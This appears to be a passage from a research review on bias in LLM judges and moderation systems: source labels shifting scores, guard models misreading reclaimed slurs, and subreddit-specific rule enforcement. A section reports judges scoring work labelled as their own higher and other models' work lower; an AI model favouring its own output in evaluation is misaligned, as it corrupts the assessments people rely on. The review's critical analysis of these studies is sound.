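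The way a judge receives a file may matter more than the filename. OpenRouter, the service Popov used to reach the models, removes the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename and the text directly in the prompt. He later ran an exploratory check with Sonnet and the exam answer in Anthropic's own system:

| How Sonnet received the exam answer | Plain filename | Filename with "Claude" | Difference |
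|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, in Anthropic's system | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file, in Anthropic's system | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

Moving from OpenRouter to Anthropic's system raised the mark for the plain file by two points, far more than any filename did. Having "Claude" in the name no longer helped there, and it lowered the mark when the file was uploaded. Anthropic's system gave Sonnet different tools and surrounding instructions, and the check does not identify which difference mattered. It covers only one model and one document, but it suggests that a bias found in one setup may not have the same direction in another.

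A filename is an ambiguous label. "Document_from_Chen" could mean that Chen wrote the document or merely sent it. Real filenames are equally vague, which makes the experiment realistic, but the ambiguity makes it harder to attribute the effects to beliefs about authorship.

### Whether newer judges are less affected

Popov's average effects look small compared with earlier ones. He notes that a 2025 study of labels on model-written blog posts found shifts of about 12 percentage points, which would be 1.2 points on his scale. Other recent results conflict on whether newer models are less swayed by labels, so Popov's smaller effects are not enough to conclude that they are.

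Source labels have almost no effect when language models grade logical reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of comments on news articles. Some of the comments contained a fallacy. The comments were labeled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label. The ratings did not differ significantly between any two conditions.

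The label affected the 505 people in the same experiment far more. On a five-point scale, they rated fallacious comments 3.35 when labeled "human", 2.53 when labeled "AI" and 2.40 without a label. They rated sound comments about the same regardless of the label.

By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that source labels affected scores in all ten models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged sets of 20 story elements that they or other models had picked from a fixed list of 200. Since no model wrote the elements, a judge could not recognise its own style. On average, the same set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt described it as "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". Which model had actually chosen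 the set made no significant difference.

Compared with no label, most judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, while some did only one of these. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to sets labelled as its own and left the rest almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 instead took 0.34 points off sets labelled as another model's.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Popov's finding that judges have no consistent preference for their own family. Telling a judge that a text is "your own" gives it more direct information than showing it "Claude" in a filename, and the two studies also asked for different kinds of judgment. The table compares the main experiments.

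| Study | Some of the judges | Question | Labels compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | o3-mini, Grok 2 | Do you agree? | Language model or no label | Under 1 point out of 100 |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Which text is better? | Human or language model | 4 to 22 points in the share of wins |
| Nahar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How logical is it? | Human, AI, mixed or no label | None significant |
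| Chae and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | How good are these story elements? | The judge itself or another model | 0.43 on a 7-point scale |
| Popov, second study | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | How well written is it? | Human or model name | 0.11 to 0.13 out of 10 |

The effects show no clear trend over time. The models least affected by a "language model" label are among the oldest in the table. The results are also hard to compare because the verdicts take different forms, and a tiny difference in score can decide a winner, as with the identity prefixes. The 16-point shift in GPT-4o's verdicts on stories might therefore reflect no more sensitivity than the 0.1-point difference between human and model names in Popov's second study.

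A fairer comparison would give an older and a newer version of the same model the same task. The two studies of paired texts come close, because one used Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other used Gemini 2.5 Flash with very similar prompts. The newer version favoured stories labelled "human" over stories labelled "language model" more strongly (22 points compared with 7), but favoured stories labelled as recent less strongly (4 compared with 9). This is weak evidence because each test had only 100 pairs, and it gives no reason to assume that newer versions are steadily less affected by labels.

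### When a source is evidence

Some of these shifts could be warranted. If someone asks whether a claim about a drug's side effects is reliable, it matters whether the writer is a pharmacist, because the text alone seldom settles whether the claim is true. If someone asks whether the same paragraph is well written, all the relevant evidence is on the page. In terms of probability, a source is irrelevant to a question if

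P(answer | text, source) = P(answer | text)

In other words, someone who has read the text learns nothing more about the answer from knowing its source.

Bayes' rule gives both the direction and the size of the change a source label should make to a judge's estimate that a claim is true. Suppose a judge, from the text alone, gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If true claims of this kind carry a "pharmacist" label twice as often as false ones, the label should double the odds to 3 to 1 and raise the probability to 75%. If anyone can attach the label and false claims carry it just as often, the probability should stay at 60%. A judge that cannot check a label therefore has to allow for the chance that it is fake.

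*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 40 people and eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, how far they trusted answers to health questions. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others, and the researchers labelled each one "human" or "AI" regardless of its true origin. This is the clearest case in which the source is relevant, because who wrote an answer can affect how far it should be trusted. Giving the "human" label some weight is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

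The source label affected how much both people and LLM judges trusted an answer. People's average trust was 3.80 out of 5 with the "human" label and 3.67 with the "AI" label, and all eight LLM judges also rated the same answers higher when the label was "human". But when the researchers averaged over the labels, people trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' (3.85 compared with 3.62), and so did every LLM judge. If those ratings reflect the quality of the answers, the label shifted trust in the wrong direction. But they may not, because an answer can sound trustworthy and still be false.

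A label can also affect how carefully someone reads. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the text of an answer more when it was labeled "AI". Checking an answer more closely because its source is in doubt is a sensible use of a label, unlike lowering its score without finding anything wrong. Sun and colleagues also found that LLM judges directed more attention per token to the label than to the answer, but attention weights don't establish what caused a rating.

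The same distinction applies to the paired texts. An "expert" label is some evidence that an explanation of a scientific topic is correct, and a 1950 date is some evidence that it is outdated. Neither is much evidence of how good a story is once someone has read it. Yet several judges reacted more strongly to labels on stories than on explanations, possibly because literary quality is harder to assess and they had less other evidence to use.

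A language model that judges writing poorly might predict literary prizes better if it used the author's reputation, since established authors probably do write better on average. The label would add information only because the model had missed something in the text. That might be useful to someone forecasting which story will win, but not to a journal editor who wants an independent reading. The editor already knows who the author is, so a grade that includes reputation would count it twice.

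Whether Taiwan should be independent does not depend on who argues for it, so Deepseek's fall from 85% to 0% is hard to defend as a use of evidence. Nationality would be more relevant if the statement reported personal experience, such as how a Chinese newsroom handles censorship. A label naming someone from China should then normally raise a reader's trust.

Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals that the models had written. The "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Feasibility can depend on who will carry out the work, so the source could in principle be relevant. But the label identified only who wrote the proposal, so even the lower feasibility scores are difficult to justify.

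These experiments can't show whether judges give a relevant source the right weight, because the researchers assigned labels without regard to whether the texts were correct. The labels were therefore uninformative within the experiments, though nothing in the judges' input indicated this. Nahar and colleagues recommend testing cases in which labels do carry useful information. Researchers could take factual claims from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, give the judge these rates, and compare its confidence with the correct answers. Ignoring the labels would then be a mistake, as it is to mark the same essay differently because of its filename.

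## Reclaimed slurs and who is taken to be speaking

The author's identity may be the most useful information for judging a text that contains a reclaimed slur. Members of the group the slur targets may use it with each other to express pride or closeness, while the same word from an outsider is usually an insult. A model that gives the same verdict regardless of the speaker will therefore get many of these texts wrong.

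### When the sentence is enough

Some uses of slurs can be judged without knowing who wrote them. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detectors on short English sentences, some hateful and others harmless but similar. For example, "You are just a [slur] to me" is hateful, while "I'm the freshest [slur] in the room" is not. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the team removed it if fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

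The team tested four systems. Two were BERT classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets from the 2019 audits. The others were commercial: Perspective API's score for "identity attack" and a product called SiftNinja. They classified only 18.5% to 39.5% of the 81 reclaimed uses correctly. Converting these figures to flag rates allows a comparison with the hateful sentences that contain slurs:

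| System | Hateful uses flagged | Reclaimed uses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson data | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| BERT, Founta data | 41.0% | 66.7% |
| Perspective API | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% |

None of the systems flagged the hateful uses more often than the reclaimed ones. The two sets probably contain different mixes of slurs, so the table does not show that the systems judge reclaimed uses to be more hateful. The verdicts clearly depended on the particular word. Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of the n-word and of an anti-gay slur (the "f-word"), but got most reclaimed uses of "queer" right. The classifier trained on the Davidson data accepted 89.5% of the reclaimed n-word sentences but none of those with "queer". The classifier trained on the Founta data has the same architecture but flagged every n-word sentence, so the training data must account for much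 of the difference.

Current guard models are better at telling harmful text from harmless text that resembles it. Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to test a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. Each system had to rank hateful statements without slurs or swearing above harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The ranking score is the probability that a system places a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The keyword list and the native speakers gave only yes-or-no answers, so for them the table shows the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences.

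| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script | Harmless English sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 52.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 51.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 26.2% |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 60.7% |
| Individual native speakers | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 | – |

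The larger guard models did much better than the smaller one in English and eight other languages, but hardly any better in Arabic or Hindi. PolyGuard was the best at ranking the English sentences but also flagged the largest number of harmless ones, so a higher cut-off would probably help it. The test used the guard models outside their usual job, which is screening requests to chatbots. All three authors have ties to a company that develops behaviour-based detection of online harm, which gives them an interest in showing that systems rely too much on wording.

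Systems fell short of native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations, but this result is little evidence of how they handle reclaimed slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) left reclaimed slurs out because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents, so only the English sentences include any. The smallest guard model flagged 52% of the English sentences with reclaimed slurs. The hateful sentences in this comparison contained no slurs, so it did not test whether a guard model can tell an attack from a reclaimed use of the same word.

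### Telling a model who wrote the post

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) provided early evidence from real users. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, a significant number of prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The study draws on research into "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade playful insults to cope with hostility. Comparing whole accounts is a crude test, however, because the two groups wrote about different things and white nationalists can express hateful ideas in polite language.

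Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, kept the text fixed and changed the supposed author. They took apparently harmless uses of slurs from tweets by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns, and turned them into 109 templates such as "I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They inserted eight slurs for LGBTQ people into each template, one at a time. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and if its author did not.

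The annotators judged 15.5% of posts harmful if written by an insider and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. The instructions account for some of this gap, because nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including attacking or stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders. An insider's post could count as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The annotators still had to decide whether an outsider's use of a slur was pejorative, and they tended to be more lenient when the outsider was quoting the slur or objecting to it.

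The team gave GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B the same definition of harm in three prompts. The first did not identify the author. The second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The third also included four examples with explanations. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flagged).

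| Model | Insider: author not given | Insider: author stated | Insider: with examples | Outsider: author not given | Outsider: author stated | Outsider: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Dorn and colleagues infer from the higher F1 scores in the right half of the table that the models treat every author as an outsider. But F1 depends heavily on how common harm is. Flagging every post would score about 0.27 for insiders and 0.90 for outsiders, so the two halves aren't comparable. Precision gives clearer evidence of over-flagging. When the prompt did not identify the author, only 18% of the posts GPT-3.5 flagged would be harmful coming from an insider, barely more than the 15.5% it would have got by flagging everything.

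Stating who the author was affected the models differently. When told that an outsider was speaking, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each caught 80% of the harmful posts, up from 64% and 54%, while Mistral's share fell from 32% to 20%. When told that an insider was speaking, GPT-3.5 improved somewhat and the other two hardly changed. The paper's results table does not support the claim in its conclusion that this information lowered F1 by 19.8% on average. The worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more with insiders' posts, and Llama 2's precision rose from 19% to 40%.

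For 464 posts, the annotators agreed that the wording itself implied the speaker was an insider, as in "some of us are actually really dumb". No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these posts, which the paper presents as its most striking result. But the reported recall figures imply that only 15 of the posts were harmful, and F1 is bound to be low when harm is that rare. False alarms are more informative. The precision and recall figures imply that Llama 2 wrongly flagged roughly 200 of the 449 harmless posts with the basic prompt and roughly 70 with the worked examples. Even 70 is a lot for posts in which the speaker's membership was plain.

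These models are old now. The posts were also chosen partly because the classifier Detoxify had scored the original tweets as highly toxic, so the false alarm rates would overestimate the rates for ordinary posts by gender-queer people. The comparison between prompts is less affected because every prompt used the same posts.

### One post, two supposed authors

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, extended this design to three communities. They chose 100 posts containing the n-word, 100 containing the f-word and 100 containing the b-word, a slur for women. Six Black annotators judged the first set, six LGBTQ annotators the second, and nine annotators from communities that have reclaimed the b-word the third. For each post, annotators answered questions including whether a moderation model should report it as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged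 to the community and then that the author did not.

The table gives the share of "yes" answers, calculated from the paper's counts, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement.

| Slur | Report if insider | Report if outsider | Alpha, insider | Alpha, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |

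Whether the supposed author was an insider made a large difference, especially for the n-word, where the share of "yes" answers more than doubled. That share rose by 30 points, so at least 30% of the individual decisions changed. Annotators would still have left nearly half of the supposed outsiders' posts alone, so a rule that only insiders may use the slurs does not describe their judgments well.

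Alpha compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For posts with the n-word and a supposed insider as the speaker, 24% of answers were "yes", so two answers drawn at random would differ about 37% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 means that annotators judging the same post differed about 30% of the time. They agreed about 70% of the time, mostly because "no" was the usual answer. With a supposed outsider, chance disagreement is about 50% and observed disagreement was about 53%, so one Black annotator's answer about a post did not help predict another's.

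The paper also reports overall alphas of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and 0.06 for the n-word. These appear to be averages across all seven questions, some of them about fine distinctions such as whether a slur was used sarcastically. The alphas for the reporting questions, which matter more for moderation, are also low. In HateCheck, where researchers wrote sentences with one clear meaning, a comparable measure was 0.93.

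Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One annotator thought a post saying that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad" was about Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Annotators received no training. Nearly half of the posts came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, so for those posts the annotators had to imagine a community member who didn't exist.

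Chance and colleagues recruited all 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research, and stated that they did not aim for a representative sample. Disagreement within such a narrow group is decent evidence that people who share an identity can still read the same text differently, but the alphas and percentages can't be taken as estimates for Black, LGBTQ or female social media users in general.

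The team also compared the answers with Perspective's identity attack score, which is the same whoever the author is. For each post, they took the difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report it, ignoring direction, and then averaged:

| Slur | Average distance, insider | Average distance, outsider | Insider minus outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 | +0.28 |
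| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 | +0.01 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.08 |

Overall, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments made assuming the speaker was an outsider. Nearly all of this difference comes from the n-word. The f-word shows almost no difference, and for the b-word the scores were closer to the judgments made assuming the speaker was an insider.

Perspective's scores for posts with the n-word may closely match annotators' judgments of outsiders' posts only because the averages are similar. Perspective never scored a post with that word below 0.40, and annotators would have reported 54% of such posts if outsiders had written them. Because the annotators agreed so little, a rough calculation suggests that a constant score of 0.54 would also have differed from their judgments by about 0.14 on average. The match therefore doesn't show that Perspective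 scores posts as a Black person would judge a stranger's. The comparison does show that the scores were far too high for posts by insiders. For the other two words, some of the largest overestimates were also clear errors, such as the score for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes that used the British slang term.

### An audit that did not name the author

With Perspective closing, Chance and Chang tested possible replacements on the same 300 posts. Each system had to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. They compared the results with the majority answer to another of the earlier questions, which asked what kind of reclamation, if any, the post would contain if an insider had written it. Posts without a reclaimed use counted as derogatory.

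Five systems answered in words. The verdicts of the other three came from outputs designed for something else:

| System | What counted as "derogatory" | Change in F1 with a fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Its own label | Rose |
| Gemma 2 9B | Its own label | Rose |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own label | Fell |
| WildChat | Its own label | Fell |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Its own label | Rose |
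| ShieldGemma 9B | Probability of a hate speech violation above 0.5 | Rose from 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | "Unsafe" | Not possible |
| WildGuard | "Harmful request" | Not possible |

Here F1 measures how well a system found reclaimed uses. About 59% of the posts were labeled reclaimed by majority vote, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with the fuller prompt. WildGuard was right 37% of the time, and its F1 was zero because it classified every reclaimed post as a harmful request.

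Agreement with the majority labels also differed by slur. Measured by Cohen's kappa, which like alpha is zero at chance level, it was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Chance and Chang connect this to criticism that AI systems reflect existing social hierarchies, though they say their results can't establish the cause.

The labels themselves could have produced much of this pattern. On whether a slur was reclaimed at all, the annotators' alpha was 0.211 for the b-word, 0.096 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. Pooling several people's answers makes a label more reliable, but only if they agree to some extent. A standard formula for the reliability of k pooled answers is

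reliability = kα ÷ (1 + (k − 1)α)

The estimated reliability of the panel's labels is about 0.71 for the b-word, with nine annotators, and 0.39 for the f-word, with six. For the n-word it is essentially zero, so a second panel of six Black annotators would probably not reproduce the first panel's labels. No system could agree closely with such labels, so the audit can't show that the systems understand the n-word worse than the b-word. It does show some indiscriminate flagging, because Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with the n-word and the f-word at high rates even when the majority of annotators called them reclaimed.

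The reference labels are based on the assumption that the author is an insider, but the basic prompt asked a "content moderation assistant" whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory without mentioning the author. A model that treated the author as an outsider might answer "derogatory" for the same reason that annotators were more willing to report outsiders. Scoring that answer as an error penalises the model for not making an assumption that the annotators had been given.

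The fuller prompt did state that the author was an insider, but it also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", described eight ways of using a slur, and told the model that it was an expert in sociolinguistics. Chance and Chang discuss the results as effects of adding definitions. Because these elements were added together, it is unclear whether GPT-4o improved because of the definitions or the clause about the author. The experiment by Dorn and colleagues better isolates the effect of identifying the author, since its first two prompts had the same definitions and only the second identified the author. Running the audit with and without each element would separate their effects.

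For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang made a simpler change, which was to exempt reclaimed language from the policy on hate speech. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts containing the n-word, the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). Most of the improvement therefore came from greater leniency toward both kinds of post, which raises the score when most posts are reclaimed but would let more real abuse through.

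Converting every output into two labels causes smaller errors. A guard model might label a post unsafe for sexual content rather than hate, although Llama Guard 3 almost always gave hate as the reason. Treating every use that isn't reclaimed as derogatory is harder to defend, because some posts used the f-word for cigarettes or the b-word for a dog. The paper describes Omni-Moderation as returning scores for categories of harm, but also as writing labels with reasons, so it is unclear how that system's labels were produced.

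### Unverified speakers and divided communities

In these experiments, the statement about the author was true by stipulation. A moderator of real posts has to estimate it. Suppose the probability that the author is an insider is p. With the rates from the gender-queer annotators, the probability that a post is harmful is

0.155p + 0.824(1 − p)

The probability that the post is harmful is 22% if p is 0.9 and 69% if p is 0.2. It crosses 50% when p is about 0.48, so a moderator who removes posts that are more likely harmful than not would keep or delete the same sentence depending on a guess about who wrote it. The rates come from one set of templates and would differ for other posts, but the decision would often still depend on the author's identity, which the text does not contain.

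A judge could use what users say about their own identity, but it usually can't check this, and leniency towards insiders would give people who want to post abuse a reason to lie. Platforms could instead infer identity from dialect, location or a user's contacts. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it supports surveillance, and warn that wrong guesses would lead to misreading the slur. Platforms would also have to estimate the race and sexuality of users who may have good reasons to keep them private.

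Some cases would be hard to judge even if the author's identity were certain. Insiders can use a slur to demean each other, and the annotators would have reported 41% of the b-word posts from insiders. People also disagree about who counts as an insider. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, although people also use it against trans people, because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. Other interviewees considered a slur's form or where it was used. One saw the n-word ending in "-er" as a stronger sign of malice than the one ending in "-a", and another described the b-word as more openly hostile in several countries outside the United States.

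A majority vote hides these differences. If four of nine annotators would report a post, it gets the same label as a post that none of them would report. The share of community members who want a post reported would be a more informative target, measured separately for when they believe the author is an insider and when they believe the author is an outsider. Researchers could then check whether a judge's score rises with that share, and whether the score changes between insider and outsider by about as much as the share does. They would need many more than six or nine annotators per post to estimate the shares well.

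Someone would still have to decide how large a share justifies removing a post, even with more annotators. One of the interviewees who discussed the f-word was unsure whether protecting one person from harm was worth possibly harming others who use the word among themselves.

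## The same comment under different communities' rules

Each Reddit community, called a subreddit, has its own rules on top of the site's and its own volunteer moderators, who make most of the decisions about what to remove. A comment that stays up in one subreddit can therefore be removed from another. r/RoastMe invites insults about people's appearance that would break the civility rules of most other communities, as Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *PluRule*. *ValueScope* (2024) found less disapproval of rude and toxic comments in r/shittyaskscience, which mocks r/askscience, than in r/askscience itself.

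### Shared and local norms

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied these differences in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), using about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits. They collected comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones were gone.

Reddit has norms at three levels, according to research summarized by Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*. Moderators enforce macro norms across most of the site, meso norms in a group of subreddits and micro norms in only one subreddit. Crossmod, a moderation tool based on that research, combined 100 classifiers for individual subreddits with eight for site-wide norms.

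A classifier that sees only the text has to give a comment the same score everywhere. If moderators would remove a comment in 30 of the 100 subreddits where it might appear, the classifier can do no better than keep it everywhere and be wrong in 30. More training data would not help, because the text doesn't show which community's rules apply. These errors may also affect some communities more than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), which counted violations of eight macro norms, warns that such counts can unfairly make minority communities look worse behaved when their norms are just different.

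### Extracting a community's criteria

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used the same removals to work out which words and phrases predict removal in each community. They trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. During training, they cut each comment into a random span and the remainder, and the classifier scored the two parts separately. In simplified form:

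log-odds of removal = s(span) + s(remainder)

Because the classifier learns to score fragments, it can later score a phrase on its own. A phrase with s = 2 would have a removal probability of 88%. The team ran a shared list of phrases through the classifiers to compare communities. These are some of the probabilities:

| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
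| "fucked up" | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| "Asian man" | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

"Russian" scores high in r/politics because users there accused each other of being Russian spies. The word itself broke no rule, so it is better to treat these scores as clues to what moderators removed than as the rules moderators applied.

A classifier can be much stricter about mentions of moderators than the moderators it learned from. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50. The team suggests that many communities tolerate little discussion of moderators, because in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod" (short for moderator). But half of all comments in the data had been removed, compared with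 about 5% on Reddit. Removal odds of 9 to 1 in the data therefore correspond to about 9 to 19 on Reddit, which means moderators removed roughly a third of such comments.

### What a community's name adds

Kim and colleagues then tested several judges on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits, with and without information about the community. BERT with community information was trained only on that subreddit's removals, while BERT without it was trained on a mixture from 60 subreddits. For the other judges, the prompt included the subreddit's name or its rules. The ranking score is AUC, as in the HateCheck comparison, but here it compares removed comments with kept ones. Guessing again gives 0.5.

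| Judge | Information about the community | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Trained on its removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT | None | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT | Name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | Written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 2 | None | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Name | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The F1 scores overstate ChatGPT's performance. If half of the test comments had been removed, as in the training data, a model that flagged every comment would score 0.67. The rise from 0.56 to 0.70 could therefore come largely from flagging more comments.

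The rise in AUC is more convincing because Kim and colleagues calculated AUC within each subreddit and then averaged the results. A judge that became equally harsh towards every comment in a supposedly strict community would keep the comments in the same order, so its AUC would not rise. The subreddit's name must therefore have changed which comments ChatGPT rated most likely to be removed.

More surprisingly, the written rules did no better than the name. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because about 70% of violations are of widely recognised kinds, such as incivility and spam, which ChatGPT already identifies, and because moderators' actual criteria often can't be inferred from the rules.

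Both are plausible, but the comparison has two other problems. First, the question in the prompt with the name was whether moderators would delete the comment, while the question in the prompt with the rules was whether the rules prohibited it. The paper describes the second prompt as including the name too, but the printed version has only the rules. Second, the rules may differ from those in force when the comments were posted in 2016 and 2017, because the team collected them through Reddit's data service, which, according to Kachwala and colleagues, supplies only current rules.

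The rules did help in some subreddits. The paper singles out five where BERT did much better than ChatGPT, and in these, ChatGPT's F1 was higher with the rules than with the name. In r/Games, for example, it rose from 0.57 to 0.70. Since the average across all 97 subreddits fell slightly, the rules must have lowered F1 in others.

### Knowledge or stereotype

A community's name could help ChatGPT if the model has learned from Reddit discussions how that community behaves. Even without that information, the model could make inferences from the name alone, as any reader could guess that a comment about Utah is off topic in r/Games. Such inferences are often right, but they are stereotypes in that they would be the same for any community with that name.

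r/fantasyfootball is a case where guessing fails. Given the name, ChatGPT had an F1 of only 0.32, compared with 0.82 for BERT. Phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal there. They are typical of people asking which players to pick, and a stranger would expect a fantasy football forum to welcome them. In fact, one of its rules bans individual threads about a user's own team. ChatGPT evidently didn't know this or didn't apply it, and its F1 rose only to 0.48 with the rules in the prompt.

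The average improvement across 97 subreddits is compatible with either explanation. Testing communities with misleading names would help distinguish the two explanations, because guesses based on the name would be wrong. Testing small communities would also help, because a language model has had little chance to learn about them. The 97 subreddits were among the largest on Reddit, so learned knowledge is probably about as useful for them as for any community.

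### Written rules and past decisions

*PluRule* covers many more communities. Kachwala and colleagues found 13,371 comments, across 1,989 subreddits, that a moderator had replied to by citing a rule. They paired each with another comment from the same discussion that had received no such reply. A judge reads the community's description and rules, then chooses which rule the comment broke or "no rules broken".

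GPT-5.2 was right 57.7% of the time at best. The paper calls this only slightly better than the trivial baseline of always answering "no rules broken", which is right 50% of the time. But that baseline never finds a violation, whereas GPT-5.2 picked the exact rule for 43.3% of violations, usually from about eight options. Its main weakness was finding violations in compliant comments, which it did 27.9% of the time. If 5% of comments broke a rule and these rates held, 1,000 comments would yield about 22 correctly identified violations and 265 false alarms.

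Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes are also debatable. In a community about Santa Monica, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and called a businessman a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, while GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others. A moderator who wanted to know whether to remove the comment would still have got the right answer.

GPT-5.2 did best on rules that most communities share. Its accuracy was 69% for civility and 63% for self-promotion, but only 44% for relevance and 43% for low-effort comments. Whether a comment is low-effort depends on how much effort the community expects, which rules seldom specify.

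A community's past decisions can give a model some of the information that the rules leave out. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, on the six *PluRule* communities with the most data. Given only the rules, Jev was right 52.7% of the time. Adding the five most similar past decisions from the same community raised this to 65.1%. With these examples, Jev named the correct rule for 62.3% of violations, up from 37.1%, and cleared compliant comments about as often as before.

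The gain was smaller (5.2 points) across the full range of communities, and a second model, Laya, did slightly worse in the six large communities when given past decisions. Past decisions also show which rules moderators cite most, so Jev may have learned more about how often each rule is cited than about what it means.

Training on a community's removals can make a bigger difference. In *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained on removals from r/AskHistorians, which has demanding standards for answers, had an F1 score of 76.9 out of 100 there, compared with 38.2 for GPT-4o without such training. In r/politics the scores were closer, at 78.1 and 72.2. But a model may not need examples from every community. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and To (2026) trained models to find which of a community's rules best applies to a comment, and report that the models work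 well on communities and rules absent from the training data.

Reddit's Rules Hub tool uses AI to check what users write against the "intent" of each subreddit's rules, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Reddit tested it in over 700 communities, and moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically.

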